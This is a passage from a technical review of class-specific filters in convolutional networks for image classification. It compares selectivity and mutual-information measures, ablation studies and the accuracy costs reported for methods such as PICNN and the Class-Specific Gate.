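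The Monarch examples whose layer the paper identifies are fully connected neurons, and the convolutional filters looked less selective. The highest index in conv5 was 0.75, but only 5 of the 100 images that activated that filter most strongly came from one class. For the most precise conv5 filter, 77 of the top 100 images came from one class, and its index was 0.55. These results support Liang and colleagues' claim that ordinary training leaves late filters entangled. They do not show how selective filters become after class-specific training, because AlexNet was not trained that way.

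### Three bus units

AlexNet might have been too old or too simple to learn good detectors, so Gale and colleagues also looked at units in two later CNNs, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They chose the units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus". ImageNet has three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so the test used 300 bus photographs among 100,000.

| Network | Training labels | IoU for "bus" | Average response to buses | Average response to other images | Selectivity index | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
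|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 27 |
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 0.15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 0.78 | 45 |

All three units respond more strongly to buses on average, but none comes close to a precision of 0.75. The first responds about three times as strongly to buses as to other images, yet its 100 strongest responses are all to images without buses. A second VGG-16 unit, which tied with the one in the table on IoU, had 53 buses among its top 100. The highest number for any of the 49 units that counted as bus detectors in the three networks was 58, for a unit with an IoU of only 0.08.

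These units are still useful. On average, 100 random images would contain 0.3 buses, so 45 is about 150 times the number expected by chance. But a high IoU doesn't guarantee that a strong response means a bus. IoU compares outlines on one collection of images, while Gale and colleagues looked at which whole photographs in another collection produced the strongest responses. Someone who wants to interpret a single prediction from its active units needs to know which photographs activate those units most strongly.

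### The ceiling on the mutual information score

Liang et al. and Guo et al. use the mutual information score to evaluate class-specific filters, and report neither informedness nor recall at perfect precision. The score accounts for both misses and false alarms, but its maximum falls as the number of classes grows.

*A Two-Stage Method Based on Multiobjective Differential Evolution for Gene Selection* gives the rule behind the ceiling, which is that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. With C equally common classes, the entropy of belonging to one of them is

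H = −(1/C) ln(1/C) − (1 − 1/C) ln(1 − 1/C)

For ten classes this is 0.230 + 0.095 = 0.325. H shrinks as C grows, because a guess of "no" is right more often and the filter can add less information.

Guo and colleagues tested PICNN with ResNet-18 on datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. The raw scores fall from 0.243 to 0.017 as the number of classes grows. Because this drop could make the method look almost ineffective with many classes, the percentages below show each score divided by the ceiling. Guo and colleagues do not make this adjustment.

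| Dataset | Classes | Ceiling | Standard score | Share of ceiling | PICNN score | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.325 | 0.191 | 59% | 0.243 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 36% | 0.026 | 46% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 32% | 0.017 | 54% |

On this scale, PICNN's filters become less class-specific when there are more classes, but the drop is much smaller than in the raw scores. The gain over standard training is largest on TinyImageNet, at about 22 percentage points, compared with 16 on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. The percentages for TinyImageNet could be off by nearly two points in either direction, because the published scores have only three decimal places.

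Hypothetical on-off filters show roughly what these scores mean. On CIFAR-10, a filter that switched on for 95 per cent of the images in its class and 2 per cent of the others would score 0.245, close to PICNN's average. A filter that switched on for 90 per cent of its class and 4 per cent of the others would score 0.195, close to the average for standard training. Real filters give graded responses and vary a good deal, so none need behave like these. But the comparison suggests that the standard network's filters were already fairly informative about single classes, and that PICNN made them moderately more so.

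The score has two limitations that rescaling can't fix. It averages over filters without requiring every class to have one, so a layer whose filters all responded only to cars would get the maximum score. It also counts any kind of relationship between a filter's response and the class, so a filter that switches off only for cars gets the top score. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014), the source of the estimation method, presents this breadth as an advantage because mutual information detects differences in spread as well as in the average.

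### The unexplained ImageNet score

Liang and colleagues report ImageNet scores of 0.626 with gated training and 0.551 with standard training. The ceiling for 1,000 classes is 0.008, so these scores are about 79 and 70 times the ceiling. Measuring in bits instead of natural-logarithm units would raise the ceiling only to 0.011.

Estimation error is unlikely to explain such a gap. Liang and colleagues used scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, which estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, by default the three nearest. The function replaces negative estimates with zero, and the score takes each filter's highest value over 1,000 classes. Both steps raise the score when the estimates are noisy, but to explain the gap, the noise would have to be many times larger than the mutual information itself.

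If, as suggested earlier, each class and the remaining images were sampled in equal numbers, the ceiling would rise to ln 2, or 0.693, and both scores would fall below it. But the standard network's score would be 80 per cent of the ceiling. To reach that level, an on-off filter would need to switch on for about 97 per cent of its class and 3 per cent of other images, an informedness of 0.94. The best of the 5,210 AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues examined reached 0.91. Equal sampling is still a possible explanation, because ResNet-18 is newer and more accurate than AlexNet and graded responses can carry more information than on-off ones, but it would mean that the average filter in an ordinary ResNet-18 is about as selective as the best unit in AlexNet.

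A score of 0.626 would also be possible if the calculation compared each filter's response with all 1,000 labels at once instead of with one class at a time. The maximum would then be ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and 0.626 would be 9 per cent of it. But a filter could score well on this measure without singling out any one class, by responding at different levels to several large groups of classes.

The instructions that Liang and colleagues published with their code cover the experiments on PASCAL VOC photographs but don't explain how the ImageNet score was calculated, so we can't tell from it how class-specific the ImageNet filters were. If the researchers used the same calculation for both networks, the gated filters still had about 14 per cent more of the property it measured.

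### A rival's re-run of the gate method

Guo and colleagues also trained a network with the Class-Specific Gate to compare it with PICNN. On every dataset they tried, the gated network's filters were less class-specific than those of a network with standard training, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues had found.

| Experiment | Network | Standard score | Gated score | Standard accuracy | Gated accuracy |
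|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.952 | 0.830 |
| Guo and colleagues, six PASCAL VOC animals | ResNet-18 | 0.203 | 0.148 | 0.782 | 0.781 |
| Guo and colleagues, STL-10 (ten classes) | ResNet-18 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.895 | 0.888 |

The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in more than the network. Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 from random weights, with 64 filters in the last convolutional layer. Guo and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and used 128 filters and a different optimizer (the rule that sets the size of each training step). Pretrained filters are already somewhat specialised, and gated training may disrupt that arrangement before it creates a new one.

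The gate method also has its own settings, such as the cap on the gates. Guo and colleagues do not say what values they chose, and the instructions for their published code include commands for standard training and PICNN but none for the gate method. Researchers who propose a method usually know how to tune it and have less reason to spend time tuning a competitor's. A poor result for the competitor is therefore hard to interpret, even if the researchers acted in good faith.

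Two details suggest that the CIFAR-10 training went wrong. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on the other two datasets. When only the filters for one class reached the classifier, the gated network's accuracy was 0.505, below the 0.588 of the standard network with randomly assigned filters. The gate method trains the network to classify well under such conditions, so a well-trained gated network should do much better, unless Guo and colleagues converted its gates into groups of filters in a way that did not match its training.

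The re-run therefore cannot refute the original result on ResNet-20. It does count against the idea that adding the gate to any network will make its filters more selective, since the score fell on all three datasets, including the two where accuracy held up. Liang and colleagues say that ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also supported their conclusions on CIFAR-10, but they give no figures for either.

The choice of network affects the score about as much as the training method does, so training methods are best compared on the same network. Among the CNNs that Guo and colleagues trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, the score ranged from 0.091 for AlexNet to 0.208 for MobileNetV2. An ordinary MobileNetV2 thus scores higher than the gated ResNet-20 of Liang and colleagues, and higher than AlexNet does after PICNN training (0.191). Comparisons on the same network favor PICNN fairly consistently: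 it raised the score in 17 of 18 combinations of six CNNs and three datasets, the exception being VGG-11 on STL-10. However, all of these results come from the researchers who designed PICNN, and they report only one score for each combination, without showing how much it would vary if they retrained the network.

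## Whether the network depends on its class-specific filters

Selectivity measures describe only how a filter responds, so researchers remove filters, a method called ablation, to see whether the network depends on them. Early tests on ordinary networks suggested that selective units matter no more than others.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They silenced one unit at a time by fixing its response at zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. They compared this increase with the unit's selectivity index using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

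On MNIST there was almost no correlation between a filter's selectivity and its importance (0.095). On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative relation, and later layers showed no relation. On ImageNet, too, removing highly selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information gave similar results.

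Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm a network and that studying them may be misleading. But class-specific training acts on the last convolutional layer, and for late layers the evidence supports only the weaker claim that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict its importance to the network.

They also found that networks which generalize poorly rely more on individual units. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorizing, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on the correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Heavy reliance on a few units may therefore be a sign that an ordinary network generalizes poorly. But this doesn't show that training a network to rely on particular filters makes it generalize worse.

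### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied in 2018 that overall accuracy does not show what selective units do. For each unit, they measured how much removing it lowered accuracy on each class. They call the largest of these losses the unit's maximum class accuracy drop.

Suppose a network recognises 100 equally common classes, each with 80 per cent accuracy. Unit A helps with only one class, and unit B helps a little with all of them.

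| Unit removed | Effect on the classes | Overall accuracy | Maximum class accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.0% | |
| A | One class falls from 80% to 0% | 79.2% | 80 points |
| B | Every class falls from 80% to 78% | 78.0% | 2 points |

Removing B lowers overall accuracy more than twice as much as removing A, although without A the network can't recognise one of its classes at all. Removing a unit that serves a single class can lower this network's overall accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy therefore favours units that serve several classes.

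Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

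Chance will inflate the largest of 365 changes in class accuracy, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues checked for this effect by randomly rotating the layer, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removing the resulting mixtures of units. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller for these mixtures than for the original units, so selecting the worst-hit class does not fully explain the damage.

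Removing groups of units lowered accuracy more than removing single units. For each class, the researchers removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units this way reduced accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

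Selectivity only loosely predicts this kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues report that more selective units tend to cause a larger maximum drop in accuracy on any one class when removed. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) puts the correlation at about −0.22, counting a loss of accuracy as a negative change, and describes it as significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

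Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class a unit's removal would hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for each class. On units from two other AlexNets, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes. A selective unit's name is therefore some evidence of its role, though it is little evidence of how much the network needs the unit.

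### Deleting object-selective units

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues removed units one at a time from fc6 and fc7, the two hidden fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19 (*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, 2020). They measured the change in error on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, chosen because the networks classified them well.

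Removing a unit usually raised the error slightly, by a median of 0.05 per cent in AlexNet's fc6. Removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in fc6 and −0.09 in fc7 for AlexNet, and −0.32 and −0.10 for VGG-19. The negative correlation also appeared in most convolutional layers, but not in the last one of either network, where class-specific methods usually act.

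Deleting object-selective units improved performance for only some of them, although the paper's full title makes the claim about such units in general. Of the about 2,050 units in AlexNet's fc6 with above-median selectivity, 597 lowered the total error when removed individually. Removing one of these 597 typically raised the error on the unit's own class and lowered it on the others. Kanda and colleagues infer that selective units help their own class at the expense of the rest. The rise on the unit's own class is informative, but the improvement elsewhere follows from how they chose the units, because if the total error falls while one class gets worse, the other classes together must get better.

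When the researchers reduced a layer to 1,000 units, a mixture of selective and less selective units gave better accuracy than either kind alone. So selective units were useful as part of a group, even though many looked unnecessary individually.

### Removing many units together

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively to allow for redundancy. They used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They ranked the units by mutual information with the class label, and by a selectivity measure based on how much a unit's responses to one class differ from its overall responses.

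When the researchers ranked the units in each layer separately, removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most damage. When they ranked all layers together, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random, which had seemed to confirm that informative units are unimportant.

They explain the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group reverses when someone combines the groups. Four hypothetical units show how this works:

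| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | 0.1 | 5 points |
| 2 | Early | 0.3 | 7 points |
| 3 | Late | 0.7 | 1 point |
| 4 | Late | 0.9 | 3 points |

Within each layer, the network depends more on the more selective unit. But across all four units, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is −0.6, because late units are more selective and early units are harder to replace.

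This can't fully account for the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also calculated the correlation within each layer and still found a negative relation in early layers and none in later ones. Batch normalization may explain part of the difference. Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their CNNs, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation between selectivity and importance in networks that had it. The number of classes may also matter, since a unit serving one class can affect a tenth of the images with the ten classes Amjad and colleagues used, but only a thousandth with the thousand classes in Kanda and colleagues' tests.

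In more recent tests, results still differ depending on whether researchers look at the whole task or at particular classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing a trained ResNet-50's most selective channels first reduced overall accuracy less than removing channels in random order. In the audio model studied in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz affected how well the model classified musical genres, while silencing randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

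### Networks trained to depend on certain filters

Liang and colleagues tested whether the gates predict such damage in their gated ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10. When they removed every filter whose gate for "plane" was above 0.5, the network could no longer recognise planes. The standard network could still recognise planes after they removed the 10 per cent of filters with the highest average response to planes, about six of the 64. The two networks differed in a similar way when the filters for planes and a second class were removed together. Liang and colleagues explain that the filters left in the gated network respond mainly to other classes and so can't replace the ones removed.

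Guo and colleagues measured accuracy using every filter except those in the cluster for one class. Low accuracy means the network needs that cluster. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Standard, all filters | Standard, cluster removed | PICNN, all filters | PICNN, cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.333 |
| Six PASCAL VOC animals | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.639 |
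| STL-10 | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.724 | 0.131 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.082 |

PICNN relied on its clusters on every dataset, but to very different degrees. On STL-10 and the animal photographs, it still classified nearly two-thirds of the images correctly without them. Across six CNN designs and the first three datasets in the table, removing the cluster left PICNN less accurate than the standard network in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was DenseNet-121 on the animals, where PICNN scored 0.763 and the standard network 0.714. Guo and colleagues suggest that this design feeds too many simple patterns from early layers into the last one, which makes the filters hard to group by class. With EfficientNet-B0, removing the relevant cluster lowered accuracy on the animals from 0.940 to 0.873.

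A cluster can also be enough to recognise a class without being necessary. The Gumbel-Softmax version of PICNN kept most of its accuracy without a class's own cluster, and was 94.6 per cent accurate with that cluster alone.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Both comparisons make it harder to find class-specific filters in the standard network. Guo and colleagues assigned its filters to classes at random, so its "cat cluster" had no special connection with cats. The accuracy of 0.950 shows that an ordinary network can do without an arbitrary set of filters, as Zhou and colleagues had already found, but not that it can do without the filters it uses for cats.

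Liang and colleagues chose the standard network's filters more sensibly, but by a different rule from the one they used for the gated network. A filter with a high average response to planes may respond just as strongly to everything else, or have little weight in the plane score. Removing it might then do little damage even if the network depends heavily on another filter to recognise planes.

The effect depends heavily on which filters are removed. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet, removing ten of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer, chosen by the damage their removal caused, lowered accuracy on a class by more than 40 points on average. Bau and colleagues did similar damage to VGG-16 by removing filters, even on images they hadn't used to choose them. An ordinary network can therefore also lose much of its accuracy on a class when a few well-chosen filters are removed.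 Class-specific training provides a list of likely filters, so the researcher doesn't have to search for them.

Severe damage doesn't show that the removed filters were selective, either. In the earlier example, the first filter responds with 0.6 to cats and 0.5 to dogs, and the second with 0.5 to cats and 0.6 to dogs. The first filter supplies the cat score and the second the dog score. If we set the first filter to zero, the network classifies every cat as a dog and still recognises every dog. The damage is the same as if we had removed a filter specific to cats, even though this filter responds almost as strongly to dogs.

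If we instead fix the first filter at its average of 0.55, a cat scores 0.55 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", and a dog scores 0.55 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", so the network makes no mistakes. Here, setting the filter to its average does less damage than setting it to zero, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found. If we test only with zeros, we can't tell whether the damage comes from losing information about cats or from losing a constant amount that the cat score needs.

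### A matched comparison

A fair test would compare two networks with the same design, initial weights and training images, one trained normally and the other trained for class-specific filters. For each class, researchers would rank the filters in both networks by the same rule, such as how much removing them hurts performance on training images. They would then remove the same number of top-ranked filters from each network and measure accuracy on new images, separately for that class and for all the others. Removing random sets of the same size would provide a baseline for each network, and repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary.

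The losses on other classes would probably be the most informative result, since both networks may fail on the chosen class. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for ski resorts, overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Complete failure on one of 365 classes could account for at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. If class-specific training separates the filters as intended, it should reduce these losses.

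A second test, on the class-specific network alone, would compare the damage from removing the filters identified by its gate matrix or clusters with the damage from removing the most harmful set a search can find. If the two were nearly equal, a reader could trust the identified filters. A much more damaging set would mean that the gate matrix or clusters had missed filters that matter.

### What removal cannot show

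Redundancy can distort even a matched test. Amjad and colleagues found signs of redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, where they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy the network's ability to classify, even though 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found the same problem on a smaller scale in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their MNIST network had only 20 units in its first hidden layer, and removing two together sometimes did more damage than the combined damage from removing each alone. For one pair, the network misclassified over half the images of the digit 6 only when both units were missing. Testing all 190 pairs of 20 units is easy, but a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, and larger groups could hide still more redundancy.

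Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing filters also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective ones. Retraining gives some further evidence. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80 per cent of the filters in one of VGG-19's two most important layers, then retrained the network. Its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) recovered to within 4 points of the original. The lost filters were therefore replaceable, although the network may have recovered by learning new filters that did the same work.

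Zhou and colleagues' results with dropout suggest that this dependence is partly due to the training method. When they randomly switched off half the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer during training, the maximum class accuracy drops became much smaller, while accuracy fell by only 2 per cent. The network could spread information about a class over many filters and still perform nearly as well. To find out whether a network needs selective filters at all, researchers have to vary selectivity during training and compare the resulting networks, as Leavitt and Morcos did by adding a selectivity term to the loss.

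## What class-specific filters cost in accuracy

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity during training lowered accuracy little and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. Researchers who train class-specific filters report almost no loss of accuracy with ten classes, but clear losses with 100 or more.

### Rewarding or punishing selectivity during training

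Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise

L = CE(y, ŷ) − α × (mean selectivity)

where CE is the usual cross-entropy and α is a weight that the researchers choose. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α punishes it. This works with the selectivity index because the index changes smoothly as the responses change, so backpropagation can follow it.

The mean selectivity is the average of the layer averages, each taken over the indices of the units in that layer. Suppose an early layer has two units with indices of 0.1 and 0.3, and a later layer has four with indices of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The layer averages are 0.2 and 0.6, so the mean selectivity is 0.4. A direct average of all six units would be 0.47, because the larger layer would count for more. If the cross-entropy is 1.2, the loss is 1.6 with α = −1 and 0.8 with α = 1.

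The term applies to every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be class-selective. For each value of α, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

### The effect on accuracy

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. With no selectivity term, the network had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its level without the term, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original 51.57 per cent. Penalties stronger than about α = −3.5 lowered accuracy by increasing amounts.

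On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. Leavitt and Morcos reduced the mean selectivity of ResNet20 by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. A version of VGG16 lost half a percentage point when its selectivity fell to a fifth of the usual level, and about one point when it fell to a tenth.

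Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy much more than reducing it did. ResNet18 lost accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, α = 0.1. At a weight of 2, accuracy was about 6 points lower when selectivity was increased than when it was reduced, which implies a loss of roughly 4 to 6 points compared with ordinary training. By α = 5, accuracy had fallen to about 25 per cent. ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell even faster as α increased.

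The result at α = 5 is weak evidence about the effect of moderate increases in selectivity. A network that assigns equal probability to 200 classes has a cross-entropy of 5.3, so perfect classification would lower its loss by 5.3. At α = 5, raising mean selectivity from 0.35 to 1 would lower the loss by 3.25 without any gain in accuracy. Training therefore strongly favors selectivity, even at the expense of accuracy. The drops in accuracy at small values of α are better evidence that selectivity itself reduces accuracy.

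Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the reward had damaged the networks in some other way. In ResNet20 it left many units "dead", or unresponsive to every image. Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers replaced ReLU with a variant that prevents units from dying. At α = 0.7, accuracy in ResNet20 had already fallen by 5 points, yet most units still responded to over 80 per cent of images. This suggests that most units had not raised their index by staying silent for nearly all images.

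Results were similar for precision, which Gale and colleagues had also measured. In ResNet20, however, precision stopped rising consistently with the index at large positive weights.

### Did selectivity move into combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty by making individual units less selective without becoming less selective as a whole. Bau and colleagues' rotation test showed that mixing units can obscure what each one responds to without changing any prediction. If training had done something similar, class-selective responses would still exist as weighted combinations of units.

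Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated the units. They used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers by finding the combinations of units in each that correlate best, so rotating a layer does not affect the result. If the penalty had only rotated the units, a low-selectivity network should resemble an ordinary network about as closely as it resembles another low-selectivity network. It resembled the ordinary network significantly less, except in ResNet18 at the weakest penalty.

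They then searched directly for the rotation of each layer that would make its units as selective as possible. The highest selectivity they could recover, averaged over the network, fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had reduced selectivity and not just hidden it.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was nearly the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that these layers are protected from the penalty by being close to the output. This makes sense because the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's pooled channels, so a network that classifies well must have class-selective combinations of those channels. In the last layer, where class-specific methods usually act, the penalty may therefore mostly have determined whether selectivity lay in single filters or in combinations of them.

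These experiments measured accuracy, not how well people could explain the networks. They can show how much accuracy a network might lose in exchange for more readable filters, but not whether selective units make it easier to explain. A network that does not need selective units could still be easier to explain with them, just as meaningful variable names help a person read a program that would run equally well without them.

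### Losses reported for class-specific training

Liang et al. and Guo et al. also compared class-specific training with ordinary training. The table gives the network's accuracy with no filters blocked.

| Method | Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Standard accuracy | Class-specific accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-Specific Gate | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 91.7% | 91.9% | +0.2 |
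| Class-Specific Gate | ImageNet | 1,000 | About 1,300 | 69.8% | 67.8% | −1.9 |
| PICNN | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 95.2% | 95.1% | −0.1 |
| PICNN | STL-10 | 10 | 500 | 89.5% | 89.6% | +0.1 |
| PICNN | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 75.5% | 72.4% | −3.1 |
| PICNN | TinyImageNet | 200 | 500 | 61.9% | 55.5% | −6.4 |

With six or ten classes, PICNN had no consistent effect on accuracy. Guo and colleagues made 22 such comparisons across ten network designs. PICNN did better in 13, worse in eight and equally well in one. The average change was a gain of about a third of a point, and 17 of the 22 differences were smaller than one point. (The Class-Specific Gate did lose 12 points when Guo and colleagues re-ran it on CIFAR-10, but that training had probably gone wrong.)

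The losses on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 ordinary ResNet18 networks on TinyImageNet. If the margins they report are 95 per cent confidence intervals, like their error bars, the accuracy of a single run typically differs from the average by about 0.4 points. PICNN's loss of 6.4 points is far larger, and amounts to about 17 per cent more errors than the standard network made. *PICNN* concludes that the method keeps the network's high discrimination power, which holds for small numbers of classes but not for these two datasets.

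### Why the results differ

The number of classes explains part of the pattern. With 200 classes, reducing selectivity improved accuracy and PICNN's attempt to increase it lowered accuracy, but neither effect appeared with ten. However, Leavitt and Morcos also lost accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 when they rewarded selectivity, while both class-specific methods avoided a loss there, so their experiment must differ from class-specific training in some other way.

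#### All layers or only the last

Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network, whereas class-specific methods target only a late layer. An early filter that detects an edge is useful for many classes, and forcing it to respond mainly to one could make it less useful for the others. Changing only late layers might therefore avoid most of the loss of accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos tested this by applying their term to only the first three or the last three layers. Penalising selectivity in the last three layers of ResNet18 improved accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the term's weight was very small. In ResNet20 it lowered accuracy. Most of the benefit of reducing selectivity seems to come from earlier layers, and they conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

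But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers still caused an immediate drop in accuracy in both networks, so the location of the layers alone does not explain why class-specific training did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10. Testing only the last convolutional layer would be closer to what Liang and colleagues did.

#### What the training rewards

The methods also differ in whether they require the filters to cover every class. The selectivity term rewards a filter for favouring any class, so a layer whose filters all responded only to cats would have the highest possible selectivity. Only the cross-entropy term would work against this. The gated path of the Class-Specific Gate has to recognise each class from the filters assigned to that class, so a layer of cat filters would have a high loss on both paths. PICNN's second pathway has the same effect. These two methods therefore push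 the filters to specialise in different classes while still letting the network classify.

This could explain the difference on CIFAR-10, though no one has compared the two kinds of training on the same network. Liang et al. and Guo et al. report mutual information scores, not the selectivity index, so we can't tell whether their networks became as selective as those that lost accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos' experiments.

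#### Shared or exclusive filters

If each filter may serve only one class, the network has to learn a feature separately for every class that uses it. The number of pairs of classes that could share a feature rises from 45 with 10 classes to 19,900 with 200. Class-specific filters should therefore reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows.

Giving each filter to a single class does not seem to reduce accuracy when there are only ten classes. Liang and colleagues used gates to do this on CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, many classes had to share filters, and their network lost 1.9 points of accuracy. PICNN, which aims to give each class its own cluster of filters, lost 6.4 points with only 200 classes. These results are consistent with sharing limiting the loss, but the comparison is weak because Liang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network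 from random weights, while Guo and colleagues started PICNN from pretrained ones. The gated network may also have lost less because its filters changed less.

Exclusivity is not a good explanation for the accuracy losses Leavitt and Morcos found on Tiny ImageNet, because the selectivity index barely drops when a few of many classes share a filter. With 200 classes, a filter that responds equally to two of them and not at all to the rest has an index of 0.99. If it responds equally to ten, its index is still 0.91.

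#### Filters for each class

A shortage of filters could also explain the loss of accuracy. Liang and colleagues used 6.4 filters per class on CIFAR-10 and about half a filter per class on ImageNet, and only the ImageNet network lost accuracy.

It is unclear whether a shortage of filters explains PICNN's accuracy losses on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Guo and colleagues report using 12.8 filters per class, or 128 for CIFAR-10. The same ratio would require 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for TinyImageNet, but the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 normally has 512. They don't state how many filters they used for these two datasets. If they kept the ratio, the losses grew even though each class had as many filters as before, so a shortage cannot be the reason. If they kept 512 filters, each class had about five on CIFAR-100 and between two and three on TinyImageNet, so a shortage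 could explain the losses. They varied the ratio on CIFAR-10 and PICNN kept its advantage over the standard network, but it had no accuracy problem on that dataset to begin with. Varying the number of filters on a dataset with 100 or 200 classes would help show whether a shortage causes the losses.

#### Fewer images and wrong clusters

The number of training images per class could also matter. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have only 500 per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so each cluster of filters is trained on fewer examples. But STL-10 also has 500 per class, and PICNN lost no accuracy on it.

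PICNN's pseudo-labels are a more plausible cause. Because they follow the network's own predictions, a network that is often wrong will often use the wrong cluster, which trains the filters of one class to recognise another. At the start of training, a random guess picks the right cluster for one image in ten on CIFAR-10 but for one in 200 on TinyImageNet. After training, the pathway that uses a single cluster was less accurate than the complete network by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.1 points on TinyImageNet.

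Giving this pathway's error less weight might reduce the loss on TinyImageNet, presumably at the price of less specific filters.

### Selectivity in the first epochs

The accuracy lost by changing selectivity also depends on when the change happens. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the networks' successive groups of layers. In the first three groups it fell quickly over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last group, where the mean selectivity index was about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 in the third group and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two.

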